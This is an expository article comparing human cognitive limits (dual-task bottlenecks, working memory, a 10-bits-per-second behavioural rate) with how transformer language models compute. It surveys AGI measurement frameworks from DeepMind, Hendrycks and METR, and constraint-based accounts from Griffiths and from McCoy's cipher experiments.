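# Cognitive-science frameworks for AI capabilities that differ from human intelligence

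## How human thought is limited and how a language model computes

Cognitive science is the study of how minds take in information, keep it and act on it. Psychologists developed most of its vocabulary (attention, working memory, reasoning, general intelligence) from experiments on people. Since the arrival of large language models, which produce text by predicting it piece by piece, researchers have used these terms to describe what AI systems can do, but they disagree about how well the terms fit. One open question is which terms still apply to a system that can read a whole book at once and run as a thousand copies. Some researchers keep the human categories. Others start from the constraints a system works under, or want tests that make no reference to humans. The term *machine cognition* refers to the information processing an AI system uses to solve tasks, and does not imply that the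 system has experiences.

### Where people have to wait

Some of the best-established limits on human thought concern doing two things at once. In the standard demonstration, participants do two very easy tasks. They press one finger for a low tone and another for a high one, and they use separate keys to respond to a second signal, such as a coloured light, that appears around the same moment. As the experimenter shortens the gap between the signals, responses to the tone take about as long as before, but responses to the light get slower. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period, and *Central as well as Peripheral Attentional Bottlenecks in Dual-Task Performance* puts it at several hundred milliseconds.

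The usual explanation divides each task into three stages: perceiving the signal, choosing the response and carrying it out. Perception and movement for the two tasks mostly run in parallel, but choosing happens for one task at a time, according to *The working memory costs of a central attentional bottleneck in multitasking*. Suppose that perceiving takes 100 milliseconds, choosing 200 and moving 100. The second task alone takes 400 milliseconds. If both signals arrive together, the participant has perceived both after 100 milliseconds but is busy choosing the first response until 300, so the second response is not finished until 600. Delaying the second signal by 50 milliseconds shortens this 200-millisecond wait by 50, and delaying it by 200 removes the wait. A stage that can handle only one item or decision at a time, so that others must wait, is called a *serial bottleneck*.

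According to *Inter-Individual Differences in Executive Functions Predict Multitasking Performance*, even a button press can delay the next response by half a second or more, which adds about seven metres to a driver's braking distance at 30 miles an hour. Many psychologists attribute the delay to a bottleneck built into the mind, but *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* also describes a rival account, in which people do tasks one at a time as a strategy. The delay sometimes persists after extensive practice, which is some evidence against the strategy account but doesn't rule it out. *Pseudo-mechanistic Explanations in Psychology and Cognitive Neuroscience* rightly criticizes hundreds of studies for attributing the delay to the stage of choosing a response without explaining why choosing should overload more easily than perceiving or moving.

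Another experiment shows a similar limit even when people don't have to respond quickly. Characters flash up in one spot, about ten a second. Nearly all are digits, but two are letters, which the participant reports at the end. According to *Attention-Setting and Human Mental Function*, people catch the first letter more than 85% of the time but may miss the second as much as 60% more often. This effect, called the *attentional blink*, is worst when the second letter comes 200 to 300 milliseconds after the first, and it fades by about 500. *Good vibrations, bad vibrations* notes that the deficit disappears when people have to report only the second letter, so they miss it because they are processing the first, not because their eyes fail to register it.

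Researchers have attributed the blink to a slow shift of attention, a jam in working memory, and suppression of the digits that follow the first letter. *Temporal attention causes systematic biases in visual confidence* suggests that the blink may also share a central bottleneck with the refractory period, and notes that people notice neither delay. Their confidence does not account for the late selection in the blink, and their estimates of their own response times omit the wait in the two-task experiment. Introspection is therefore a poor guide to where human thought is serial.

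Working memory, the few items a person can hold in mind and use at one moment, sets a different kind of limit. The older estimate was about seven items. The usual estimate is now three or four, based largely on psychologist Nelson Cowan's work on tasks that keep people from rehearsing or grouping the items. Grouping lets people hold much more because the limit is mainly on the number of items, and one item can be a whole familiar pattern, or chunk. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) recounts that chess masters recall boards using chunks that novices lack.

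### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024), neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so ten bits are enough to choose among about a thousand.

Their leading example is a typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute. That is two words a second, or ten characters. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, much less than the number of keys would suggest, and the sum is

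$$2\ \tfrac{\text{words}}{\text{s}} \times 5\ \tfrac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \tfrac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 10\ \tfrac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}}.$$

Zheng and Meister define the information rate as the uncertainty about what a person will do in the next second, $H(A)$, minus the uncertainty that remains given the task and everything the person has done so far, $H(A|C)$. For a perfect copyist, the second term is zero because the manuscript determines every keystroke. The definition deliberately leaves out a good deal. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that hitting a different key counts as information, but hitting the same key harder or blinking between keystrokes does not, because the text comes out the same.

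Slow finger movements might explain the figure of ten bits per second, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then puts on a blindfold and solves it. A cube has about $2^{65}$ arrangements, and one record holder needed roughly 5.5 seconds of study, which gives 11.8 bits per second. The record for memorising the order of a shuffled pack of cards gives about 18 bits per second, and the record for memorising binary digits gives about 5. Other rates in their table are higher, at 39 for speech, 28 to 45 for reading, and 30 to 50 for recognising objects in a half-second glimpse. Ten bits per second is therefore only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

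The senses take in information much faster than behaviour expresses it. The same paper estimates that a single cone, one of the eye's colour-sensitive cells, can transmit about 270 bits per second, and that the six million cones of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. Rounded to a billion, that is a hundred million times the rate of behaviour. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the sensory figure is a capacity that includes every distinguishable flicker of light, useful or not, while the behavioural figure includes only what matters to the task. The optic nerve, which connects the eye to the brain, already carries ten times less than the cones. Even so, counting differently seems unlikely to remove a gap of that size.

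In a 2025 comment in *Nature Neuroscience*, Britton Sauerbrei and J. Andrew Pruszynski argued that the behavioural limit of 10 bits per second appears to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which includes standing, walking and recovering from a stumble. Xie and Alanwar report their argument that this control engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. But Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that he found the argument for the limit "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. The objection seriously weakens 10 bits per second as a figure for the whole human being. It weakens the comparison with language models much less, because that comparison concerns reading, writing and deliberate choice, and the two sides agree about those activities.

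Zheng and Meister attribute much of the gap to a shift from parallel to serial processing. The retina sends a million signals at once, yet people follow only one conversation at a party, and even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another. Nobody knows why people cannot think in parallel, and a shortage of neurons does not obviously explain it. Simulated circuits of about 2,000 neurons can reproduce simple decision-making, and the human prefrontal cortex has as many neurons as thousands of fruit flies. In *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be smaller if people had a thousand parallel thoughts, each at 10 bits per second.

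### How a language model computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer takes in tokens and predicts the next one. A *token* is a word or a piece of a word, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, often a hundred thousand or more. Software cuts the input text into tokens and replaces each with a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, commonly dozens in a large model, and each layer has two parts.

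One part is *transformer attention*, the operation by which a language model combines information from all earlier tokens at once. Take the sentence "The kettle had boiled dry, so Marta filled it." At the token "it", the layer computes a short vector called a query. For "it" and for every token before it, the layer also computes a key and a value, again short vectors. Comparing the query with each key gives a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The output for token $i$ is the weighted sum of the values:

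$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{\,q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the length of a query. If "kettle" receives a large weight, the vector at "it" then carries information about a kettle. A layer usually performs many of these operations in parallel, each with its own learned numbers, so one may link pronouns to nouns while another tracks punctuation. The other part of the layer is a small neural network that transforms each token's vector separately. The layer adds the results of both parts to the vector and passes it on.

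A *forward pass* is one run through all of a model's layers, and the standard design uses the same number of layers for a hard question as for an easy one. The layers must run in order, because each needs the output of the one below, but within a layer the hardware can process all the tokens of a given text at the same time. *Serial depth*, the number of computing steps that must happen one after another, therefore hardly depends on the length of the text. In this sense, a model reads a book at once. Many current models accept a 100,000-word novel, or perhaps 130,000 tokens, as a single input, though in practice the hardware may process it in several large blocks.

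A language model writes one token at a time. At the end of each forward pass, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and starts another pass. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 passes, which must run in order because each pass needs the token chosen in the one before.

A model can also use that loop to work through a problem in steps. Asked for 17 times 24, it may first write that 17 times 20 is 340, then that 17 times 4 is 68, and then add the two. Intermediate reasoning that a model writes out as tokens and then reads back is called a *chain of thought*. Because each written result becomes input to later passes, the model can do more steps in sequence than it has layers. A model with 80 layers does 80 layer-steps in sequence for one token, but up to 80,000 over a chain of a thousand tokens. This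 matters because some computations seem hard to split into steps that can run simultaneously, a limit that computer scientists have studied formally.

Everything a language model has learned is stored in its weights, billions of numbers set during training that ordinary use doesn't change. Because the weights are a file, an operator can load them onto a thousand machines and have a thousand identical copies without further training. The copies diverge only through differences in the text they receive and randomness in choosing tokens. While they run, none has access to another's work unless somebody arranges it, typically by passing text between them. People can't be copied this way. Xie and Alanwar point out that two brains share no memory and can communicate only through movement and the senses, so a second expert has to learn the subject from the beginning.

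### Two meanings of attention

Human attention and transformer attention are different processes, though the shared word makes them easy to confuse. *Human attention* selects a limited amount of information for further thought, so a person may miss what they do not select, like the second letter in the attentional blink. Transformer attention is a weighted sum. The weights compete because they add up to one, but the formula gives every earlier token some weight, however small, and the model repeats the operation many times, at each token and in each layer. One part of the model can give a large weight to one token while another part uses a different token. We therefore cannot infer anything about human attention from the formula, or about transformers from the attentional blink.

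A language model could still contain something that performs the same function as human attention, but outside the mechanism called "attention". Global workspace theory, which treats consciousness as a broadcast channel of limited capacity, suggests one place to look.

### Three alleged differences

Much of the argument over which concepts fit AI systems comes back to three alleged differences from people.

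*Parallelism* means doing many computing steps at the same time, within one model or across many copies. *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024) contrasts computers, which can test millions of possibilities in parallel, with the human brain, which can test only a few on the time scale of thought.

*Scalability* is how far performance improves when a system gets more computing power, time or copies. Zheng and Meister expect machines to excel at every task people now perform, simply because computing power keeps doubling.

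The remaining claim is that machines have *no serial bottleneck*. Xie and Alanwar argue that the rate of human language matches the serial stage of human cognition, and that machines have no such limit. In their view, human language suits the slow pace of human listeners, and two AI agents have no need to use it with each other.

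## The view that human faculties are the right map

A machine could differ from people in all three of these ways and still do much of what psychologists test. It could read a thousand pages at once and also remember, reason and plan, whether well or badly. Many researchers therefore keep the categories psychologists developed for people and measure how well a system does in each.

The first argument for using human faculties as the map is that there are few alternatives. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls humans the only existing example of general intelligence. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a machine whose abilities are as broad as a person's. A list of human abilities also includes things that AI tests tend to leave out because everybody can do them, such as remembering yesterday's conversation. Psychologists have also spent a century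 building tests that isolate one ability from the rest. Such tests are useful because an AI system can often complete a broad task without using the ability a person would use. For example, a chatbot with no lasting memory can appear to remember an old conversation if its software pastes the text into the input. A test aimed at memory is more likely to expose the gap.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

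*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives the most detailed version of this view.

The framework divides cognition into ten faculties. Perception takes in information, and generation produces text, speech or actions. Learning acquires knowledge and skills, memory keeps them, and reasoning draws valid conclusions. Attention focuses limited resources on what matters to the task. Executive functions serve goals by planning, holding back habitual responses and switching between tasks. Metacognition is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking, such as knowing how likely its answer is to be right. The last two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the other eight. An appendix splits all ten into narrower abilities. Memory, for instance, includes remembering to buy milk on reaching the shop and forgetting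 information that is out of date.

The framework scores what a system does, not how it does it. Burnell and colleagues take this distinction from the vision scientist David Marr, and it lets them compare a brain with a transformer without first settling how either works. For example, psychologists usually divide memory into short-term and long-term stores, but those are mechanisms of the human brain, so the framework measures only how much a system retains, for how long and how accurately.

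Testing has three stages. First, the system does a broad set of tasks, each aimed at one ability. The tasks should be private, or "held out", because repeating answers from the training data is little evidence of ability, and an outside party should check both the tasks and the results. Next, people do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The proposed sample represents adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, the equivalent of an American high-school degree. The last stage turns the results into a *capability profile*, which has a separate score for each ability. Each score is the percentage of people the system outperforms. For example, a system that beats 730 of 1,000 people on the memory tasks is at the 73rd percentile for memory.

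Burnell and colleagues expect a system below the median in even one faculty to struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median in all ten faculties matches at least half of the sample, and one at the 99th percentile in every faculty matches almost anyone in it. They concede that nobody has yet shown how a weakness in a particular faculty affects practical work.

So far this is a plan for measurement. The paper's profiles describe hypothetical systems, and the authors find large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public contest to build the missing tests. The case for using human faculties is strongest for these four, because they are where psychology has most to add to ordinary AI benchmarks, but they also have the least data.

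### One score from human ability tests

Hendrycks and colleagues score AI systems against a definition of AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most major intelligence tests now follow. Psychologists developed the theory through factor analysis. They gave many different tests to many people, looked for groups of tests on which the same people did well, and treated each group as the sign of an underlying ability. The theory places general intelligence at the top of a hierarchy, with a set of broad abilities below it and many narrow ones below those. The groupings come from differences between people, so they don't show whether machine abilities are correlated in the same way.

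The definition has ten domains worth ten points each. The table gives one sample task for each domain and the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Domain | Sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the letter missing from "do_r" | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a word problem about buying pens | 4 | 10 |
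| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around fixed dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick out the net that does not fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
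| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Name the colour of an image as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Over two years of development, the mathematics score rose from four points to full marks, while the score for long-term memory storage stayed at zero. That zero is expected in a system whose weights don't change in ordinary use. Researchers call such a profile *jagged* because some scores are very high and others very low, where a human's would be more even. The totals for these older models are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026, but the method is still the clearest example of human test theory applied to machines.

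The total score is the weakest part of the framework. A century of evidence about human abilities supports the list of domains much better than it supports the total of 57. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to weighting the domains equally, because a system with full marks everywhere else but no ability to store new memories would score 90. Reynolds doubts that such a system deserves to be called generally intelligent. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory doesn't require equal weights. Hendrycks and colleagues chose them to reward breadth, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rightly separates choices of this kind from the theory.

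The list of faculties also depends on who draws it up. Both teams started from human psychology and ended with ten headings, but not the same ten. Mathematics is a tenth of the Hendrycks score, while Burnell and colleagues divide it between reasoning and problem solving. Burnell and colleagues treat social cognition as a whole faculty, but the closest item in the Hendrycks scheme, working out what somebody else believes, is worth only two points in a hundred. Both lists can still be useful, but there is no single human map, and a machine's apparent strengths depend partly on which list the tester picks.

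### Task length in human working time

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, uses a different human measure, the time people need to complete a task. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, in human expert time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

To find it, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks as fast as they can. It averages their successful times, runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve, which can be written as

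$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the model's horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. With $\beta = 0.7$, to take a round figure, a task a quarter as long as the horizon would have a success rate of about 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the agent works, as is often assumed. Agents typically finish several times faster than people. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour one, because a thousand workers or copies of a model could divide them up. The measure is meant for work in which each step depends on earlier ones, such as debugging a program where every repair reveals a new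 fault.

The time a task takes people is an imperfect measure of how hard it is for a machine. In METR's tests, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks that took people a similar amount of time could therefore be trivial or impossible for the model, depending on some factor other than duration.

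Horizons have nevertheless grown more than a thousandfold. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By then METR was running out of hard tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour figure as 5.3 to 66 hours, and adds that the human times for the longest tasks are more often guesses than measurements. When METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, it could establish only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that just five of the 228 tasks were that long. Estimates for recent models are also sensitive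 to the statistical modelling, and METR (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake cut their horizons by up to 20%.

In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer tasks. In that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Cotra reports that it doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025.

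The update also included work that calls for judgment, and the models did worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI's internal figures are also lower. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. On this work, the task length at which agents succeed half the time would be a few hours at most, far less than a working week. Naam, in *The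 Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that METR's chart badly misleads people about what AI can do on the job.

The two results are easier to reconcile than Naam suggests, because they measure performance differently. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the answers. The people whose times set the human baseline are as new to the work as a new hire, whereas a company's own staff know its code and habits. METR warns that performance drops when people judge the whole result, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that we can learn almost nothing of substance from the benchmark, partly because the human sample is small and consists of METR's peers. A biased sample could easily make a horizon wrong by a factor of two or three, but it could hardly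 produce a thousandfold rise, because old and new models are compared with the same human times. The trend is therefore well supported for tasks with checkable answers, but the figure of "a working week" applies only to those tasks.

### Where the map strains

Burnell and colleagues think that some aspects of human cognition will probably not matter for machines, and that machines will certainly develop abilities that do not fit neatly into their framework's taxonomy. Some such abilities already exist, such as perceiving distance with lidar, a laser-based sensor, or producing an image directly.

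The taxonomy includes one such ability, "text perception". People read by sight or, with braille, by touch, while a language model receives text as tokens. Burnell and colleagues list text perception as a separate form of perception, though they grant that it is not strictly a fundamental human capability. They still use a human standard for it, which is that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on the page. This is a reasonable test of comprehension, but it gives no credit for the unusual way a model takes in text. A model that takes in a novel in a few large blocks would get the same mark as a person who spends a weekend reading it, if they gave the same answers. The model's mistakes are unusual too. It may follow a difficult contract but get the spelling of a word in it wrong, because tokens hide the letters.

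Hendrycks and colleagues count speed as a tenth of general intelligence, following human intelligence tests, which often include it. Burnell and colleagues want to measure speed everywhere but do not count it as a faculty, because a machine's response time depends on hardware and network connections as well as on thinking. Their argument is stronger, because a person's reaction time is fairly stable, while an operator can make the same model answer faster by moving it to better machines.

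A familiar test can also measure something different when a machine takes it. Adding a number to a short list and reversing it tests a person's ability to hold the items in mind, but a language model's list remains in the input, where transformer attention can reach it at every step. GPT-4 got full marks for working memory with text and zero for on-the-spot reasoning, which would be a very odd combination in a person. Psychologists call an ability inferred from test scores, such as working memory, a *construct*, and they have spent decades checking what the scores predict about people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that none of this checking shows whether test items adapted for a machine measure the same property in it. The DeepMind framework applies so widely because it ignores how a system gets its answers, but examining that process is the most obvious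 way to find out whether they do.

Then there is the top of the scale. Suppose that the best of 1,000 people can repeat 200 digits after one reading, that one machine can repeat 201, and that another can repeat a million. Both machines outperform everybody, so both get the highest possible percentile, and a chart of percentiles over time would show a flat line between them. All that the sample can tell us is how rare a better person would be. If none of $n$ randomly chosen people beats the system, then with 95% confidence the share of the population that would beat it is at most about

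$$\frac{3}{n},$$

or 0.3% for a sample of 1,000. The size of the machine's lead does not enter into the formula. A general sample also contains few specialists. A system could beat all 1,000 people at mathematics and still be worse than most mathematicians, and Burnell and colleagues themselves call for further scrutiny of any system at the 99th percentile throughout. They mention requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

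A better statistical model helps up to a point. Burnell and colleagues suggest item-response theory, which places task difficulty and test-taker ability on one scale. That scale can continue above the best person as long as there are tasks hard enough to tell the machines apart. METR's curve has much the same form, but it uses the time a person needs for a task in place of difficulty, which is why it could follow models from 30-second tasks to ones that take a working week. But METR could only estimate that time for tasks that would take a person years, and there is no such time for a task that no person can do.

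### Why people still want the comparison

Defenders of the human map can accept nearly all of this and reply that human ability is the reference point people care about. An employer choosing between an accountant and an AI system wants to know how the two compare, and an exact score on a test no accountant has taken would not help. Burnell and colleagues say that a machine with every human cognitive capability would mark a historic moment and make possible uses such as universal assistants, and nobody could recognise that moment without measuring people. They also present the taxonomy as a starting point that later versions will extend.

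The reply is convincing where machines fall short of people. If most adults can do something and a system can't, the ability is clearly possible, its absence will probably matter to somebody, and there is a definite level to reach. The reply is less convincing where machines are ahead, because people provide neither a level to reach nor a name for the ability. A set of tasks based on human faculties will also tend to miss machine abilities that nobody has thought to look for.

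An interest in comparing machines with humans does not mean that a machine's abilities are made up of human faculties. A spelling test may show that a model does worse than a schoolchild, but predicting that the model will also have trouble counting the letters in a word requires knowing that it processes text as tokens rather than individual letters.

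## The view that constraints explain the difference

One way to predict where a machine will fail is to look at the conditions that shaped it. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) starts with the conditions that shaped people. He uses a method from Marr and others, who explained a feature of the mind by finding the problem it solves and working out the ideal solution. Earlier researchers had applied the method to one ability at a time, such as vision or reasoning. Griffiths instead argues that all human problems share three limits: people have limited time, a single brain of fixed capacity, and no way to copy the contents of one brain into another. Many of the faculties psychologists study then look like consequences of these limits, and there is no particular reason to expect a machine without the limits to share those faculties.

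### Time, computation and communication

People have limited time, which limits the data they can learn from. Even a long life contains less than a million hours of experience, and a person who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would be killed before seeing them all. People therefore have to learn from a few examples, which requires a good *inductive bias*, the machine-learning term for anything other than the data that influences what a learner concludes.

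To study such biases, Griffiths recommends Bayesian inference, which combines a prior expectation with evidence. Suppose a forager expects a share $m$ of the mushrooms in a wood to be poisonous, and holds this expectation as firmly as if it came from $a$ earlier mushrooms. After $n$ new ones, of which a share $f$ are poisonous, the forager's estimate is

$$\frac{a\,m + n\,f}{a + n}.$$

The prior has a weight of $a/(a+n)$. If $a$ is 10 and the forager has seen only five mushrooms, two-thirds of the estimate still comes from the prior, so the forager needs a good prior.

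Griffiths suggests that evolution supplied many human biases, and compares it to *metalearning*, in which a program learns how to learn. One well-known method looks for starting weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\sum_t L_t\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_t(\theta)\big),$$

where $L_t$ is the error on task $t$ and the expression in brackets gives the weights after one small step of learning on that task, with $\alpha$ setting the size of the step. The best starting weights may do badly on every task at first, as long as a single step of learning fixes that. The search for $\theta$ corresponds to evolution, and the step to learning within one life.

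Limited computation forces people to break problems into parts. If each step of a six-step plan offers ten choices, there are $10^6$ possible plans. A planner who first fixes a halfway point has two three-step problems with $10^3$ plans each, or 2,000 in all. However, the best route may not go through that point. Griffiths's example is the Rubik's cube. Twenty moves are always enough to solve it, but listing the shortest solutions takes a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human methods take around 50 moves, pass through intermediate goals such as finishing one side, and fit in a short booklet. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) argues that tight limits also help make it possible to learn new concepts. If a learner can combine only five basic elements at a time, chunking, or storing a useful combination as one unit, brings ideas of up to 25 elements within reach.

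The matching tool is *rational metareasoning*, which treats thinking as something with a cost. A rational agent with limited resources picks the computation $c$ that achieves

$$\max_c \Big[\max_a E_{p_c(x \mid a)}[u(x)] - \text{cost}(c)\Big].$$

Here $a$ is an action, $u(x)$ is the value of an outcome $x$, and $p_c(x \mid a)$ is the probability the agent gives to that outcome after doing computation $c$. If another minute of thought would raise the expected value of the best action from 10 to 12, the minute is worthwhile only if spending it on thought loses less than 2 in value elsewhere. A rule of thumb that sometimes goes wrong can therefore be the rational choice. Griffiths thinks this is why people look error-prone to psychologists and impressively efficient to computer scientists.

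Limited communication explains why people have language, teaching, writing and institutions such as scientific journals, which help them use what others have learned. The tools for studying this constraint come from research on distributed algorithms, in which many processors with limited contact solve one problem. Suppose 100 farmers are evenly split between two beliefs about when to sow, and this year's harvest was four times as probable under the first belief as under the second. If young farmers choose teachers in proportion to how probable each teacher's belief made the harvest, about 80 of the next 100 will hold the first belief and 20 the second. This procedure, which computer scientists call a particle filter, gives the same proportions as Bayes' rule, even though no farmer applies the rule.

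The limits also make one another worse. A slow brain would matter less if people had unlimited time, and a short life would matter less if they could connect their brains or transfer their memories to one another.

### What changes when a limit goes

OpenAI trained its 2020 language model, GPT-3, on more than 400 billion tokens. Griffiths calculates that a person talking nonstop at 150 words a minute would need over 5,000 years to produce that many words. With this much data, the learner's starting point matters much less. After 10,000 mushrooms, the forager's prior carries only 0.1% of the weight. Griffiths notes that engineers have often had more success collecting data than designing better biases.

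Having more computation available affects planning in a similar way. As the formula's penalty for computation shrinks towards zero, the best computation is whichever one finds the best action, however long it takes, and subgoals are no longer useful. Griffiths uses this to explain why Go experts found some moves by AI systems alien. A program might choose a move for a small expected advantage many turns later, with no intermediate goal for an expert to recognise.

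Direct copying removes the limit on communication and also relaxes the other two limits. If a thousand people each practise a skill for 100 hours, each person still has only 100 hours of experience. But an engineer can train one network on the records of a thousand machines, 100,000 hours in all, and copy the resulting weights to every machine. Griffiths remarks that being eaten by a tiger need not be a bad outcome for a system that can pass its data to another copy. He suggests that such systems might not need teaching or language.

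### Explaining a model by its training

We can't tell what a machine will be like just from knowing which human limits it lacks. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), which Griffiths coauthored, therefore examines what language models learn to do. It compares this approach to the way biologists explain animal memory. Clark's nutcrackers, which hide thousands of seeds a year, do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend much less on hidden food. A language model's main training task is autoregression, which means predicting the next word in text from the Internet. McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones, and better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even where probability should be irrelevant.

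Their running example was the shift cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of one, "cat" becomes "dbu". All 25 shifts need the same procedure, but three of them are much more common online. A shift of one is the natural illustration, Julius Caesar used a shift of three, and forums use 13 to hide spoilers. The researchers gave GPT-4 100 ordinary sentences in each cipher, told it the shift and included an example. It decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of one and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two. A person who could decode the first two ciphers would have little trouble with a shift of two. GPT-4 also decoded at least half the sentences with a shift of 13, but under 3% with any of the uncommon shifts.

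McCoy and colleagues then kept the shift at 13 and varied the hidden sentences. GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of improbable ones, which the researchers had made by swapping in unlikely words and shuffling the order. Bayes' rule shows why probability might matter:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output}).$$

For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second makes no difference. For an imperfect decoder, the second can outweigh the first. If the coded letters favour "a bridge of their owl" over "a bridge of their own" by nine to one, but "own" is a thousand times more likely than "owl" to end the sentence, then "own" is about 111 times more probable overall. GPT-4 made this substitution. With a shift of ten, which it could barely decode, it once replaced a sentence about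 a doctor with the start of Hamlet's soliloquy.

A sorting test helps rule out the simpler explanation that rare tasks are just harder. GPT-4 put words into alphabetical order correctly 80% of the time and into reverse order 32% of the time. The difficulty of working backwards probably doesn't explain this gap, since GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in ascending order (82%) and descending order (80%). Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as its reverse, but mentions the two numerical orders at much closer rates. The fact that tokens hide the letters can't explain much of the cipher result either, since GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of a list of 1,000 single-token words.

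The fit is imperfect, since GPT-4 did better with shifts of one and three than with 13, which is by far the most common shift in the web text that the researchers searched. The experiments are good evidence that training predicts a model's errors, but they don't measure how far those errors differ from human ones, because the researchers tested no people. McCoy and colleagues suspect that people have many of the same tendencies to a lesser degree.

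### What happened with reasoning models

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, having trained it with reinforcement learning to write a chain of thought before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated several of the tests on it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. Before testing, they thought the new training might either remove the old pattern or leave it in place, so the theory did not predict a particular result.

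The pattern was weaker in o1 but still present. On shift ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. The gap between common and rare tasks nearly disappeared. GPT-4 had scored 76% at joining the first letters of a list of words and 3% at joining the second letters, while o1 scored 100% and 99.9%. But when the researchers made the sorting and cipher tasks harder, o1 again did better on the common versions.

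In 2023, McCoy and colleagues counted any setting with the predicted gap as support, even if a model scored near 100% on both versions in other settings. This makes their claim very hard to refute. The length of o1's chain of thought is a fairer test, because it can vary even when accuracy is near 100%. The rare version took far more tokens in two of the five pairs of tasks, ciphers and acronyms, and about the same number in the other three. These results give the theory some support, but the effect is far from general.

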